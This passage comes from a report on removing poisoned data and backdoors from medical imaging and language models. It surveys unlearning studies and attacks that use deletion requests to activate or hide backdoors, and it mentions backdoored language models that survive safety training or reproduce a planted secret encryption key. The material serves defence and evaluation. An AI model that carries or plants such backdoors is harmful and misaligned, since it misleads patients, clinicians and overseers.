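These are among the few results for backdoor repair on medical images. An attack success rate of zero means that no image with the trigger received the attacker's label, but those images may still have received wrong labels. Yu's settings replace the representation entirely, so every flagged image gets the same answer, whatever disease it shows. This includes the 8% to 10% of clean images that the program flags by mistake. In a hospital, it would be safer to send flagged images to a radiologist and ignore the substituted answer. Yu does not report the accuracy of the medical models without the defence, so readers cannot tell from the table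 how much the method reduces accuracy.

How well the method works also depends on the network's design. On two of eight designs, VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the attack still succeeded 89% and 72% of the time on average, because the program did not detect anything unusual about the images with triggers. The method failed completely against an attacker who had trained the backdoor to survive the replacement, with attack success rates of about 99.6%. Such an attacker needs control of the training program, which a vendor's employee might have but an insider at a hospital's image archive would not.

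### Deleting documents from a retrieval system

Deleting a false document from a retrieval system works immediately and needs no training. Porter and colleagues suggest preferring retrieval systems for patient data that change often or depend on consent, where clinical performance permits.

The deletion has to cover more than the original file, because the retrieval program may hold separate entries for overlapping passages and copies of recent results. If a clinician pasted the model's wrong answer into a patient's record, and the system also retrieves from records, the false claim can return after the document is deleted. The developer should search for text derived from the document and then repeat the questions that first produced the wrong answer.

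This process doesn't change the model's parameters. If someone fine-tuned the model on the same document, the developer has to treat that as a separate case of poisoned training data. Porter and colleagues note that unlearning can then address only what fine-tuning added, not what the base model had already learned. If the base model learned the same false claim from the web, it may repeat the claim with no document to support it.

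When a vendor hosts the model, the hospital cannot change or inspect the parameters. It can delete its own documents, stop using the model, or go back to an earlier version if the vendor still offers one. For anything else it depends on the vendor, so Porter and colleagues suggest that before buying, hospitals ask for evidence that the vendor can remove data.

### Matching the method to the case

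In the worked case, retraining is affordable and the list of poisoned images is incomplete, but the evidence points to one hospital. The developer should withdraw the model or roll it back, then retrain on the 190,000 images from the other 19 hospitals. Meanwhile, a radiologist can reread the affected hospital's 3,000 X-rays labelled "no finding", since all the known poisoned images have that label. This is far less work than rereading the whole training set, and would let the developer return the hospital's sound images to the training data later.

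Other cases call for other methods. The table assumes that the hospital has already stopped using the poisoned version.

| Model | Access to the parameters | List of poisoned records | Suggested method | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression or another small model | Full | Complete | Full retraining, or certified removal if the developer added noise in training | The certificate weakens with each deletion |
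| Small or medium network | Full | Complete | Full retraining | Needs the original data and a clean starting network |
| Small or medium network | Full | Incomplete, but the source is known | Retraining without that source | Loses the source's sound records |
| Network trained in shards by hospital | Full | Incomplete, but the hospital is known | Switching off that hospital's model | Each model has seen only one hospital |
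| Large network | Full | Complete | Dampening or SCRUB | No guarantee, and accuracy may fall |
| Large network | Full | Incomplete, but the trigger is known | Linear decomposition or trigger-invariant training | Little or no medical evidence |
| Network whose parameters must not change | Can read representations | None, but the attacker's label is known | Flagging unusual inputs for a radiologist | Flags many clean images and misses some triggers |
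| Model hosted by a vendor | None | Any | An earlier version, or another model | The hospital cannot verify the vendor's repair |
| Retrieval system | Not needed | False document identified | Deleting the document and its copies | Leaves anything the model learned in training |

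## Checking whether the poison is gone

The X-ray model in the worked case passed ordinary tests while it was poisoned, and it could pass them again after a failed repair. The developer therefore needs a check that would expose any remaining backdoor.

### What to measure and compare

A reliable check measures the attack success rate, accuracy on clean images and any influence the removed records still have. The developer compares each result with that of a model trained without the poison.

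To measure the attack success rate, the developer copies the mark onto new X-rays of diseased lungs and counts how many the model labels "no finding". A small test can miss a low success rate. If the true rate were 1%, a test on 300 images would show no successes about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The developer should also count how many marked X-rays get the right diagnosis, because a repaired model can stop answering "no finding" and give a different wrong answer.

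Accuracy on clean images shows what the repair has damaged. Any influence the poisoned data still has on the parameters may be harmless, but it can also be a weakened backdoor that later training restores.

In the worked case, the comparison model should be the one trained on the other 19 hospitals' images, not one retrained after an incomplete search. Training this model several times shows how much the results vary by chance. If five such models miss between 6% and 9% of marked disease, a repaired model that misses 8% looks normal and one that misses 15% does not.

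A developer who already has a clean retrained model could use it instead of the repaired one, so comparing the two is most useful for testing a repair method on a smaller training set. The developer plants known poison in that set, repairs one model, retrains another without the poison and compares them. After applying the method to the full model, the developer can still measure its attack success rate and clean accuracy directly.

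### Why failure on the forget set proves nothing

Many evaluations check whether a model now performs badly on the records it was supposed to forget. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, explain why this is weak evidence that the model has forgotten them. A model retrained without the forget set should fail on it if it contains every picture of one kind of object, but should still do well if it contains random ordinary pictures. If it contains pictures that the original model got wrong, nobody can predict how the retrained model will do.

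*Lethe* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in federated medical imaging, shows the problem in models that outline organs and lesions. The researchers retrained each model without one participant's images, then tested it on those images. The Dice score measures, from 0 to 1, how well the model's outline overlaps with the correct one.

| Images | Dice score on the removed images, original model | Dice score after full retraining |
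|---|---|---|
| Bowel polyps (Kvasir-SEG) | 0.570 | 0.557 |
| Bowel polyps (CVC-ClinicDB) | 0.700 | 0.697 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC-2016) | 0.860 | 0.864 |

The retrained models had never trained on these images but outlined them almost as well, because they had learned the same skill from the other participants' images. An unlearning method that made the score drop sharply would have damaged the model.

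Poisoned records further complicate the check because their labels may be false. In the worked case, a clean model's predictions should differ from the label "no finding" on most of the 240 listed images. A repaired model's predictions could also differ because it has memorised new answers for those 240 images, and it could still miss disease in the next patient whose X-ray has the mark. If the attacker had used correct labels, a clean model's predictions should match them.

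Membership inference is the usual alternative, but a weak attack gives false reassurance. When Pawelczyk and colleagues used a simple loss threshold, most unlearning methods appeared to succeed. Even before unlearning, the threshold could reliably identify almost none of the records, so it could hardly have revealed a failure.

### A test with planted noise

Pawelczyk and colleagues propose planting records whose influence is easy to measure. Before training, the developer adds a different random noise pattern ξ to each of a few hundred images, leaves the labels unchanged, and keeps both the noise and the original images. These images serve as probes. After training, the developer calculates g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the original image, and gives each probe the score

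I = (g · ξ) / (ε · |g|)

where ε is now the standard deviation of the noise. If the model has no trace of the noise, g is unrelated to ξ, and the scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If training on the noisy image has left a trace, the mean moves away from 0.

A linear classifier shows where the trace comes from. One training step on a noisy image changes the weights by

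−η · (p − y) · (x + ξ)

so the weights now contain a faint copy of the noise. The gradient with respect to the pixels is (p − y) · w, which contains that copy too, with its sign reversed. The scores therefore tend to be negative, and their distance from 0 measures the influence.

Pawelczyk and colleagues added noise to 750 of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10. Noise that the model had never trained on gave a mean score of 0.013. The planted noise gave −0.346 before unlearning and −0.234 after one of the methods they tested, so about two-thirds of the measured influence remained.

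The number of probes determines how small an influence the test can detect. The standard error of the mean is 1/√n, which is 0.058 for 300 probes. A mean of 0.2 in either direction is about 3.5 standard errors from 0 and would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 tests, so it is clear evidence that influence remains. A mean of 0.05 would be inconclusive with 300 probes and would require about 4,800 to be equally clear evidence.

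The test takes about half a minute on an image classifier and does not require hundreds of reference models. However, the probes must be in the data before training starts, so the developer in the worked case can't use them to check the already poisoned model. The developer could plant 300 probes in the training data for the rehearsal model or for the next version. The probes also measure only their own influence, and unlearning might remove scattered noise but leave a backdoor, or the reverse.

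### Eight methods with a complete list of the poison

Pawelczyk and colleagues then tested eight unlearning methods under favourable conditions. Each method received a list of every poisoned record and could use up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. The models were ResNet-18, a common convolutional network trained to classify CIFAR-10 images, and a 355-million-parameter GPT-2, which classified film reviews as positive or negative.

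They used four kinds of poison. Indiscriminate poison lowered the image classifier's overall accuracy. Targeted poison made it misclassify one chosen photograph. To plant a backdoor in GPT-2, they falsified the answers for 355 training reviews that mentioned Disney, which made the word a trigger. The fourth kind was the planted noise, which they used on both models.

The table gives the results for the image classifier with 750 poisoned images. The last column shows the share of noise probes that the test identifies at a false positive rate of 1%. Perfect unlearning would reduce this share to 1%.

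| Method | Accuracy after indiscriminate poison | Accuracy after noise probes | Probes identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 81.7% | – | 2.8% |
| Full retraining | 89.2% | 89.9% | 1.0% |
| Continued training on the retain set | 87.7% | 90.2% | 2.8% |
| Continued training with added noise | 10% | 87.3% | 1.5% |
| Continued training of the last three layers | 71.2% | 90.2% | 2.7% |
| Retraining of the last three layers from scratch | 49.9% | 88.8% | 2.6% |
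| Gradient ascent | 10% | 62.1% | 1.8% |
| Gradient ascent with training on the retain set | 10% | 85.0% | 2.4% |
| SCRUB | 85.5% | No figure given | No figure given |
| Selective synaptic dampening | No figure given | No figure given | No figure given |

Random guessing among ten labels would give an accuracy of 10%. The paper's table lists three methods at that level, although its caption mentions only the two that use gradient ascent.

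Continued training worked best against indiscriminate poison, recovering about 80% of the lost accuracy, but it had no effect on the noise probes. Adding noise to the training steps removed more of the probes' influence than any other method with a published figure, but it was one of the three methods that recovered 10% of the accuracy lost to indiscriminate poison. The two methods that changed only the last layers increased the damage from the indiscriminate attack.

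In Pawelczyk and colleagues' tests of indiscriminate poison, SCRUB raised accuracy from 69.6% to 84.2% with 1,250 poisoned images, though continued training did better at 86.7%. They nonetheless write that SCRUB completely fails against this kind of poison.

Gradient ascent removed some of the targeted poison, but lowered accuracy by well over ten percentage points. The other methods had little effect on it. This test used fewer cases than the others because the attack failed on 71.2% of the 100 photographs chosen as targets, which left nothing to unlearn in those cases.

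No method removed the backdoor from GPT-2. Retraining its last layers left the model with 0% accuracy and a 100% attack success rate. When 2.5% of the reviews contained noise probes, the test identified 14.3% of the probes at a false positive rate of 10%. Continued training with added noise reduced the identification rate to 11%, close to the ideal of 10%, but accuracy fell to 81.4%, compared with 88.5% for a retrained model. SCRUB reduced the identification rate to 13% with a similar loss of accuracy.

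These results are strong evidence against trusting a method just because it worked on another task or another kind of poison. They do not settle the worked case, because the study's only backdoor was in a language model and none of its image attacks used a visible mark with false labels. A separate study of incomplete lists suggests that this kind of poison may be easier to remove.

### Why the methods failed

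One possible explanation, from Pawelczyk and colleagues, is that poisoned records may move the parameters further than ordinary records do, so a method with a limited number of training steps runs out before it has moved them back. They tested this with logistic regression on features from ResNet-18. Removing 384 poisoned images and retraining moved the parameters much further than removing 384 random clean ones. The explanation also fits the results for continued training on the full network, where accuracy after indiscriminate poison rose from 83.7% after two passes to 87.7% after ten.

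Pawelczyk and colleagues also suggest that clean data push the parameters in the wrong direction. The simple model with one weight v for the mark is an extreme case, because unmarked images never change v. To test the idea, they poisoned a linear regression trained on 10,000 artificial records. Clean records moved the parameters nearly at right angles to the direction that would have undone the poison. If this is generally true, a method has to use the poisoned records to reverse their effect.

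Both experiments used much simpler models than a deep network. The experiment on direction also used indiscriminate poison. Continued training largely repaired the damage from this kind of poison in ResNet-18, so clean data must be able to counteract some poison in real networks. Gradient ascent does use the poisoned records, but it ruined accuracy.

### When part of the poison is missing

In practice, searches rarely find all the poisoned data. In experiments by Goel and colleagues, selective synaptic dampening removed a simple backdoor when a tenth of the altered images had been identified, whereas retraining needed most of them. The researchers measured success by accuracy against the true labels on images with the trigger, so a method got no credit for replacing one error with another.

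The same study included a second kind of corruption, in which the researchers swapped the labels of half the cat images and half the dog images in the training data. Dampening brought no improvement, however many of the altered images were identified. Retraining gave steadily better results as more of them were found.

The difference seems to lie in how the model stores the corruption. With the backdoor, a few parameters were up to 800 times as important for the forget set as for the rest of the data, while no parameter reached 200 times with swapped labels. The model's response to a trigger that always looks the same can depend on a small set of parameters, which dampening can shrink, but confusion between cats and dogs involves features that the model also needs for correct answers.

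This may also explain why dampening failed to remove the noise probes in the experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues, even with a complete list. Each probe had its own noise pattern, so the probes shared no feature that a few parameters could encode. They attribute the failure to the attacks in their study being more adversarial than the simple trigger.

Dampening again worked with a small part of the list on Goel and colleagues' lymph-node images, which the model classified as containing cancer or not. SCRUB also worked well, though it had done poorly on everyday photographs. With only two possible labels, moving away from the attacker's label always leads to the right one, which isn't true for an X-ray model that chooses among 14 findings.

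The study's conditions were easier than a real search in two ways. The known images were a random sample of the poison, whereas a detector tends to find the most conspicuous ones. If the 60 missed images in the worked case have fainter marks, a repair based on the other 240 may not cover them. The lists also contained no clean images flagged by mistake. The detector in the earlier invented example flagged 1,997 clean images along with 270 poisoned ones. With that list, dampening would still shrink v to about 1.3% of its original value in the simple model, but a real network might lose useful features along with the trigger.

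### Backdoors that come back

A repair can weaken a backdoor enough for the model to pass a test, yet leave the backdoor easy to restore. For example, suppose the simple model reports disease when the probability is at least 50%, and diseased lungs with no mark get 88%.

| Model | v | Probability of disease with the mark | Exposures to poisoned images before the model misses the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
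| Never poisoned | 0 | 88% | About 143 |
| Partly repaired | −1 | 73% | About 82 |
| Barely repaired | −1.8 | 55% | About 19 |

All three models report the disease, so all three have an attack success rate of zero. But if the developer continues training on data that still contain the 60 missed images, the backdoor returns during the first pass in the barely repaired model and during the second in the partly repaired one. The developer can detect this weakness by comparing probabilities as well as final answers. They can also briefly train copies of the repaired model and a clean one on a few marked and mislabelled images, and see whether the backdoor forms faster in the repaired copy.

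Further training sometimes removes a planted behaviour. In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*, Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025) taught Gemini Nano, a small language model with 1.8 billion parameters, to answer one programming request with code that contained a fixed secret key. An attacker who knew the key could read anything the code encrypted. The researchers poisoned one-fifth of the 1,000 fine-tuning examples, and the best versions of the model reproduced a 100-character key exactly.

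The researchers then fine-tuned the poisoned models on ordinary programming examples. Afterwards, no part of any key appeared in the answers, and the perplexity of the planted answer rose above 750, from close to 1 in the models that had learned the key. The rise in perplexity matters because one wrong character spoils a key, so a search for exact matches could have missed a backdoor that was only slightly damaged.

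By contrast, in a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, backdoors survived several kinds of safety training, including further fine-tuning and adversarial training. Lin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. First, the secret key was unlike anything in the ordinary programming examples, while the backdoors in the earlier study resembled the material used for safety training. Second, the earlier study counted a broader range of outputs as success, such as any vulnerable code, which a damaged backdoor can produce more easily than an exact key.

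A clinical backdoor may be closer to the persistent kind, because a false drug dose or a missed finding is a short answer that does not depend on a long sequence surviving. Neither study tested this directly, and Lin and colleagues did not try to restore the key with a few new poisoned examples. A hospital should repeat the test with the trigger after every later update.

In federated learning, an attacker may also take part in the repair. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (Wang, Liu and Ma, 2025) describes malicious participants whose updates during unlearning keep the shared model poisoned. The attack defeated existing methods of federated unlearning. It did not defeat the paper's proposed defence, in which the server estimates what each participant's update should be and checks the estimates. A developer therefore cannot rely on a test made halfway through a federated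 repair.

### What researchers have tested in medicine

The lymph-node experiment by Goel and colleagues is one of the few medical tests to combine a planted trigger, an incomplete list of the poisoned data and a comparison with retraining. Yu's tests on brain scans and COVID-19 X-rays also used triggers, but the method tested leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Most medical research on unlearning is about removing genuine data that patients or hospitals withdraw.

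*Federated Unlearning Made Practical* (2025) is an example. It used prostate MRI scans from six data providers, treated each provider as a participant in federated learning, and studied how to remove a participant's contribution from a model that outlines structures in the scans. It tested the withdrawal of a participant, not the removal of poisoned data. Performance on the removed scans can be informative in such a project. In the prostate study that Porter and colleagues cite, full retraining reduced that performance substantially, but in *Lethe* it barely changed. This is probably because real providers have different scanners and patients, whereas *Lethe* created its participants by dividing one collection into shares of different sizes, so they all had the same kind of image.

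In *AMNESIA*, Davoudi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, on 8,820 published patient notes, then on questions and answers about them. None of this data was poisoned. They then tried to make the model forget between 5% and 25% of the patients, and scored both its knowledge of the remaining patients and its forgetting of the deleted ones from 0 to 1.

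Two of the four methods preserved knowledge of the remaining patients but scored below 0.15 for forgetting when the deleted patients were chosen at random. A third scored above 0.9 for forgetting, but only because the model had collapsed into repeating the same tokens, and its knowledge score was close to zero. The fourth balanced forgetting and preserving knowledge better until the forget set reached 20% of the patients, when its model collapsed too.

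The researchers had also held back two questions about each patient. With the two methods that preserved knowledge, the model's answers to these questions were close to the original model's, so information from the notes was still accessible. A backdoor in a language model could go undetected in the same way. If a developer tests only the exact wording in the poisoned records, the model may pass and still give the harmful answer to a new wording.

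In *REMEDI*, Sharma, Chunchu and colleagues (2026) also tested only the deletion of genuine records, but they included a retrained model for comparison. Their models predicted ten common diagnoses from hospital notes. The table shows results for one of them, BioLinkBERT, after attempts to make it forget 128 records, half of which resembled records it kept. The F1 scores are averages over the ten diagnoses. In the last column, 0 means a membership inference attack does no better than guessing.

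| Model | F1 on new patients | F1 on the forget set | Membership inference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Retrained | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Gradient ascent with training on the retain set | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| SCRUB | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.01 |

Anyone who checked only the forget set would think gradient ascent alone had achieved perfect forgetting. Sharma and colleagues conclude that SCRUB offers the best balance of usefulness and privacy. Its accuracy supports the claim about usefulness, but the privacy scores cannot show that it protects privacy, because the attack could hardly detect the records in the original model. In a separate test with 64 records, the retrained model scored worse (0.07) than the original (0.03), although it had never trained on those records. With so few records, differences of this size could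 easily be due to chance.

MLLMU-Med is the closest of these benchmarks to data poisoning. In *From Learning to Unlearning*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaVA-Med, which answers questions about medical images, on two sets of unwanted material. One set contained invented personal details, such as names and appointment dates, and the other contained 300 wrong or outdated answers about skin conditions. The wrong answers resemble targeted poison, but the benchmark includes no trigger or attack success rate. The table shows how much of the reference answers' wording the model reproduced.

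| Model | Private answers | Wrong answers | Correct answers kept alongside the wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 19.4% | 32.1% | 35.4% |
| After fine-tuning | 71.1% | 48.6% | 58.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 63.6% | 48.1% | 58.4% |
| Gradient ascent with training on the retain set | 44.3% | 16.1% | 27.6% |
| Gradient ascent while matching the old outputs on the retain set | 49.7% | 39.7% | 47.1% |
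| Training to answer "I don't know" | 25.5% | 48.9% | 62.4% |
| The previous two methods combined | 64.0% | 46.2% | 57.2% |

Training the model to answer "I don't know" removed most of the private details but had no effect on the wrong medical answers. Only one method sharply reduced the wrong answers, but it also halved the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones. Its score of 16.1% is lower than the model's score before it had learned any wrong answers, which suggests that the method damaged the model more than it repaired it.

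Word overlap is also a crude measure of medical error, because a wrong answer can share most of its words with the right one. A model that stops giving the wrong answer also does not necessarily give the right one. The tables include no model retrained without the wrong answers, so they don't show how close any method came to a proper repair.

### The check in the worked case

The developer in the worked case retrains without the affected hospital's images, so most of the doubts about approximate methods don't apply. But another hospital's data may also contain poison. To check, the developer can run each of 1,000 new X-rays of diseased lungs through the retrained model twice, once with the mark and once without.

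Only the X-rays whose result changes when the mark is added or removed are informative. Suppose the model misses the disease in 14 X-rays only when the mark is present, and in 6 only when it is absent. If the mark made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen about 12% of the time, so the result is not a reason for concern. A split of 60 to 6 would almost never happen by chance.

Even then, the mark might just cover part of the lung. The developer should repeat the test with a different mark of the same size in the same place. If both marks cause misses, they are probably hiding the disease. If only the attacker's mark causes them, the retrained model still has the backdoor, and the search for poisoned records has to start again at the other 19 hospitals.

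## Screening deletion requests for attacks

The developer in the worked case decides which images to remove. If patients and partner hospitals can also request removals, they make some of those decisions, and they may have supplied poisoned data. The survey *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes harmful requests that an attacker invents at the time of deletion from attacks that someone prepares during training and completes with a deletion request. Prepared attacks are harder to screen for because the request itself can be genuine.

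### Records that hide the poison

*Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) introduced camouflaged poisoning. The attacker adds poisoned records to the training data, along with camouflage records that cancel their effect, so the trained model behaves normally. Later, the attacker asks the developer to delete the camouflage records. The poisoned records stay, and the updated model makes the error the attacker wanted.

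Suppose the insider in the worked case had submitted 900 more marked images of diseased lungs, this time with correct labels. Only a quarter of the marked images of diseased lungs would then have the false label "no finding". In the simple model with one weight for the mark, a marked X-ray of diseased lungs would get about a 75% probability of disease, so the model would report the disease. The insider would then request the deletion of the 900 images.

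| Training set | Total images | Marked, false label | Marked, correct label | Probability of disease with the mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request | 200,000 | 300 | 900 | About 75% |
| Retrained after the request | 199,100 | 300 | 0 | About 25% after one pass, then lower |

The retraining removes every trace of the 900 images from the model, and a certificate saying so would be true. The problem comes from the 300 images that nobody asked to delete. Di and colleagues expect any approximate method that imitates retraining well to produce the same result, and their attack also worked against the one approximate method they tested.

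Their experiments had the narrower aim of making a model misclassify one chosen photograph. Every altered training image kept its correct label. On CIFAR-10, the attacker altered 300 images as poison and another 300 as camouflage. When the poison worked, the camouflage hid it at least 70% of the time on four networks, but only about 30% of the time on two others. On two small subsets of ImageNet, the attacker altered about 13% of the training images, and the poison worked in 25% to 50% of attempts. Those figures come from only about five attempts per setting.

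Di and colleagues argue that even a low success rate is a threat, because an attacker can rehearse on a private copy and use only an attempt that works. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 89%. However, the attacker needs gradients from a similar trained model and must already have the image they want the model to get wrong. In a hospital, that image would usually be an X-ray that nobody has taken yet. A backdoor suits an attacker better because its trigger works on future patients' images.

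### Backdoors that a deletion activates

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, combined camouflage with a backdoor. They altered 4% of the training images, 1% to plant the trigger and 3% to suppress it, and again kept all the labels correct. The attacker then requested the deletion of 250 camouflage images from CIFAR-10, or 150 from ImageNet-10, a set of ten ImageNet classes. They tested two-shard SISA as well as two approximate methods. First-Order applies gradient ascent to the forget set, and PUMA reweights the remaining records to compensate for the deletion.

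| Unlearning method | Attack success on CIFAR-10: before → after | Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10: before → after | Attack success on ImageNet-10: before → after | Clean accuracy on ImageNet-10: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SISA | 8.9% → 89.0% | 91.4% → 90.8% | 10.7% → 80.3% | 80.3% → 80.1% |
| First-Order | 12.7% → 87.9% | 93.4% → 83.2% | 14.4% → 82.1% | 83.2% → 76.5% |
| PUMA | 13.7% → 87.0% | 93.4% → 80.8% | 13.8% → 80.7% | 83.6% → 70.1% |

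A developer would notice the loss of accuracy after using the approximate methods. But Zhao and colleagues report a similar loss after deleting the same number of clean images, so the developer could not tell from the loss that there had been an attack. With SISA, accuracy barely fell.

The SISA result is surprising because the request covered only a sixth of the 1,500 camouflage images in CIFAR-10. In the simple model, deleting a sixth of the 900 camouflage images would lower the probability of disease only from 75% to about 71%, so simple cancellation can't explain the result. The attacker had prepared the images by simulating both training and deletion, which may have made a few of them unusually important.

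The attacker has to supply a lot of data. With equal numbers of trigger and camouflage images, the backdoor already worked 30.8% of the time before any deletion. An attacker in the worked case would need 8,000 images, most of what one hospital contributes, if success depends on the share of altered images, but 2,000 might be enough if it depends on their number.

Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P. (2025), in *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors*, describe an attack called UNCLEAN that uses no camouflage records. The attacker places a faint trigger on images from several classes, again with correct labels, so the model receives conflicting signals and learns only a weak backdoor. The attacker then requests deletion of clean images from classes other than the target, which removes part of the conflict and strengthens the backdoor. About 5% of the training images were poisoned. The table shows attack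 success rates for handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST) and two collections of photographs.

| Model | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 27.7% | 26.5% | 28.3% | 27.4% |
| Bad Teacher (a deliberately poor model guides the forgetting) | 84.1% | 67.9% | 78.2% | 77.4% |
| Fisher Forgetting (changes the parameters that matter for the forget set) | 88.2% | 93.4% | 92.7% | 91.7% |
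| Boundary Unlearning (shifts the boundaries between classes) | 94.2% | 89.1% | 88.5% | 81.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 47.6% | 84.3% | 78.6% | 84.1% |
| Random labels | 60.1% | 69.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% |

These models were weak to begin with, correctly classifying only 70.8% of the retained images for CIFAR-10 and 39.6% for STL-10. In 17 of the 20 tests, unlearning also pushed accuracy on the forgotten images below 20%, which retraining would do only if the request covered nearly a whole class. Some of the effect may come from damage that the unlearning methods cause. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the attack on CIFAR-10, its success rate rose from 14.3% to 83.5% with SISA, but only from 22.8% to 41.7% with First-Order.

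Because the deleted images are clean, inspecting them does not reveal an attack. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs triggers, never identified the attacker's label. Arazzi and colleagues had more success with I-BAU, a defence that makes a model less sensitive to small changes of any kind. On CIFAR-10, it reduced attack success after Fisher Forgetting from 92.7% to 59.4%, still far too high for clinical use.

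### Deleting the evidence

An attacker can also use deletion to hide a backdoor they have already used. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls this a revocable backdoor. It works as soon as training ends. The attacker later requests the deletion of some of the poisoned records, so that anyone who then examines the model finds little evidence of the backdoor.

The researchers poisoned 5% of the training images, then deleted 250 of them from CIFAR-10 or 100 from ImageNet-10. They designed each trigger for one approximate unlearning method, either First-Order or UnrollSGD, and tested it against both.

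| Images | Trigger designed for | Attack success before deletion | After First-Order | After UnrollSGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | First-Order | 98.4% | 25.1% | 4.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | UnrollSGD | 97.3% | 12.9% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet-10 | First-Order | 79.3% | 13.7% | 0% |
| ImageNet-10 | UnrollSGD | 85.2% | 16.9% | 7.0% |

Clean accuracy fell by 3 to 14 percentage points, so the deletion was noticeable. The unlearning methods also explain part of the result. The success rate of an existing backdoor not designed to be revocable fell from 98.5% to 46.0% with First-Order and to 17.6% with UnrollSGD.

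Song and colleagues tested only approximate methods, but retraining would probably preserve the evidence in this case. The 250 deleted CIFAR-10 images were a tenth of the 2,500 poisoned ones, and a retrained model would still learn from the other 2,250. But if the insider in the worked case could get all 300 poisoned images deleted, even retraining would remove the backdoor. An investigator would then need an earlier version of the model and a log of what each request removed. The drawback of keeping an old version is that it still contains the influence of patients who asked for their data to be deleted.

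### Requests that slow the developer down

Some attackers may want to make deletion expensive. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022), in *Hard to Forget*, attacked the certified removal method of Guo and colleagues. The errors of its quick updates add up, and the developer has to retrain once the running limit on them, β, exceeds what the training noise can hide:

β > σ · ε / √(2 · ln(1.5/δ))

Here σ is the strength of that noise, and ε and δ set the strength of the guarantee. The attacker slightly alters their own records before training so that deleting them raises β as fast as possible.

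The researchers counted how many deletions a logistic regression could handle with quick updates before it had to retrain.

| Data | Ordinary records | Attacker's records |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, all ten | 71.6 | 18.5 |
| Handwritten digits, 3 and 8 only | 132 | 8.2 |
| Clothing | 119 | 38.9 |
| Human movement, from sensors | 42.2 | 9.0 |

Full retraining takes about 1,000 times as long as a quick update, so for the digits 3 and 8, the attack raises the average time per deletion from about 8.5 quick updates to about 110. Accuracy barely changes, so ordinary tests do not reveal the attack. Attackers without the real training data did just as well using similar data.

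More noise and a stronger penalty on large weights make the attack less effective. With one such setting, the model handled 512 of the attacker's deletions before retraining, but its accuracy was about three percentage points lower. Marchant and colleagues note that the attack cannot slow down methods whose running time does not depend on the data. The threat to a hospital is probably small, because certified removal mostly applies to simple models, which are quick to retrain.

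### Requests that damage the model

Most unlearning methods assume that the forget set was in the training data. In *Unlearn and Burn*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when it wasn't. Their attacker submits images that look like training images but contain small changes, chosen so that unlearning the images ruins the model. They attacked gradient ascent and two variants that are also designed to preserve the model's performance on the retain set.

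Deletion requests for 10 to 100 images were enough to damage the model. When the attacker had full access to it, accuracy on new images fell to as low as 3.6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet. For attackers who could only query the model, the paper's summary reports 8.5% on CIFAR-10, but its detailed results show a fall of at most 38 percentage points, which would leave accuracy at about 50%. The attacker could also damage accuracy on one class while keeping the drop on the others below ten percentage points. In a hospital, such a request could make a model miss one disease in other patients while still appearing accurate overall. *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (2023) describes a similar attack by a user with only ordinary access to the model's answers.

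Huang and colleagues tried six ways to check a submitted image against what the developer had stored, including image fingerprints and pixel-by-pixel comparison. None worked well against small changes. A legitimate requester might send a compressed copy, and the malicious images were often closer to the originals than such copies.

A better procedure is to use the request only to find the stored record, and then unlearn the stored copy. Hospitals can do this easily, since a patient can ask by name and date of birth without sending an image. However, an attacker can still choose which genuine records to delete. Huang and colleagues drew 3,000 random sets of ten CIFAR-10 training images and unlearned each set by gradient ascent. The worst set raised the error on the retain set to 30.9%, compared with 3.8% for a normal set. In 2024 they considered the risk of real attacks low, because few organisations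 had deployed unlearning.

### Deletion requests in federated projects

In federated learning, the server has no stored records to compare with a deletion request. It receives only a model update from the hospital requesting deletion and cannot verify that the update reflects the deletion of real records.

*FedMUA* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) showed that one participant can use deletion requests to change the model's prediction about a person at another institution. In its example, a bank lowers the credit rating of a rival's customer. The paper reports an 80% success rate when 0.3% of requests were malicious. The attacker must know whose prediction to change and control some relevant training records, but does not need to know the model's design or parameters.

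The malicious updates were much larger than legitimate ones in the early rounds, so Chen, Lin and colleagues propose that the server find large updates and shrink them. Like other limits on updates, this could also shrink legitimate updates from a hospital with unusual patients, which might leave its valid deletion incomplete.

*BadFU* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies camouflaged backdoors to federated learning. The malicious participant trains on both backdoor and camouflage records, so its updates look ordinary, and later asks the server to remove the camouflage. Small projects may be more exposed, since one hospital can hold most of the examples of a particular disease. The paper gives a hypothetical example of a hospital that marks its own X-rays so that the model always rates them low-risk, which would reduce scrutiny from insurers. The experiments used standard benchmark datasets.

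Evidence from photographs, images of digits and clothing, and movement-sensor data shows that deletion can activate or conceal an attack, but not how often this would work on X-rays or health records.

### Who could make such requests

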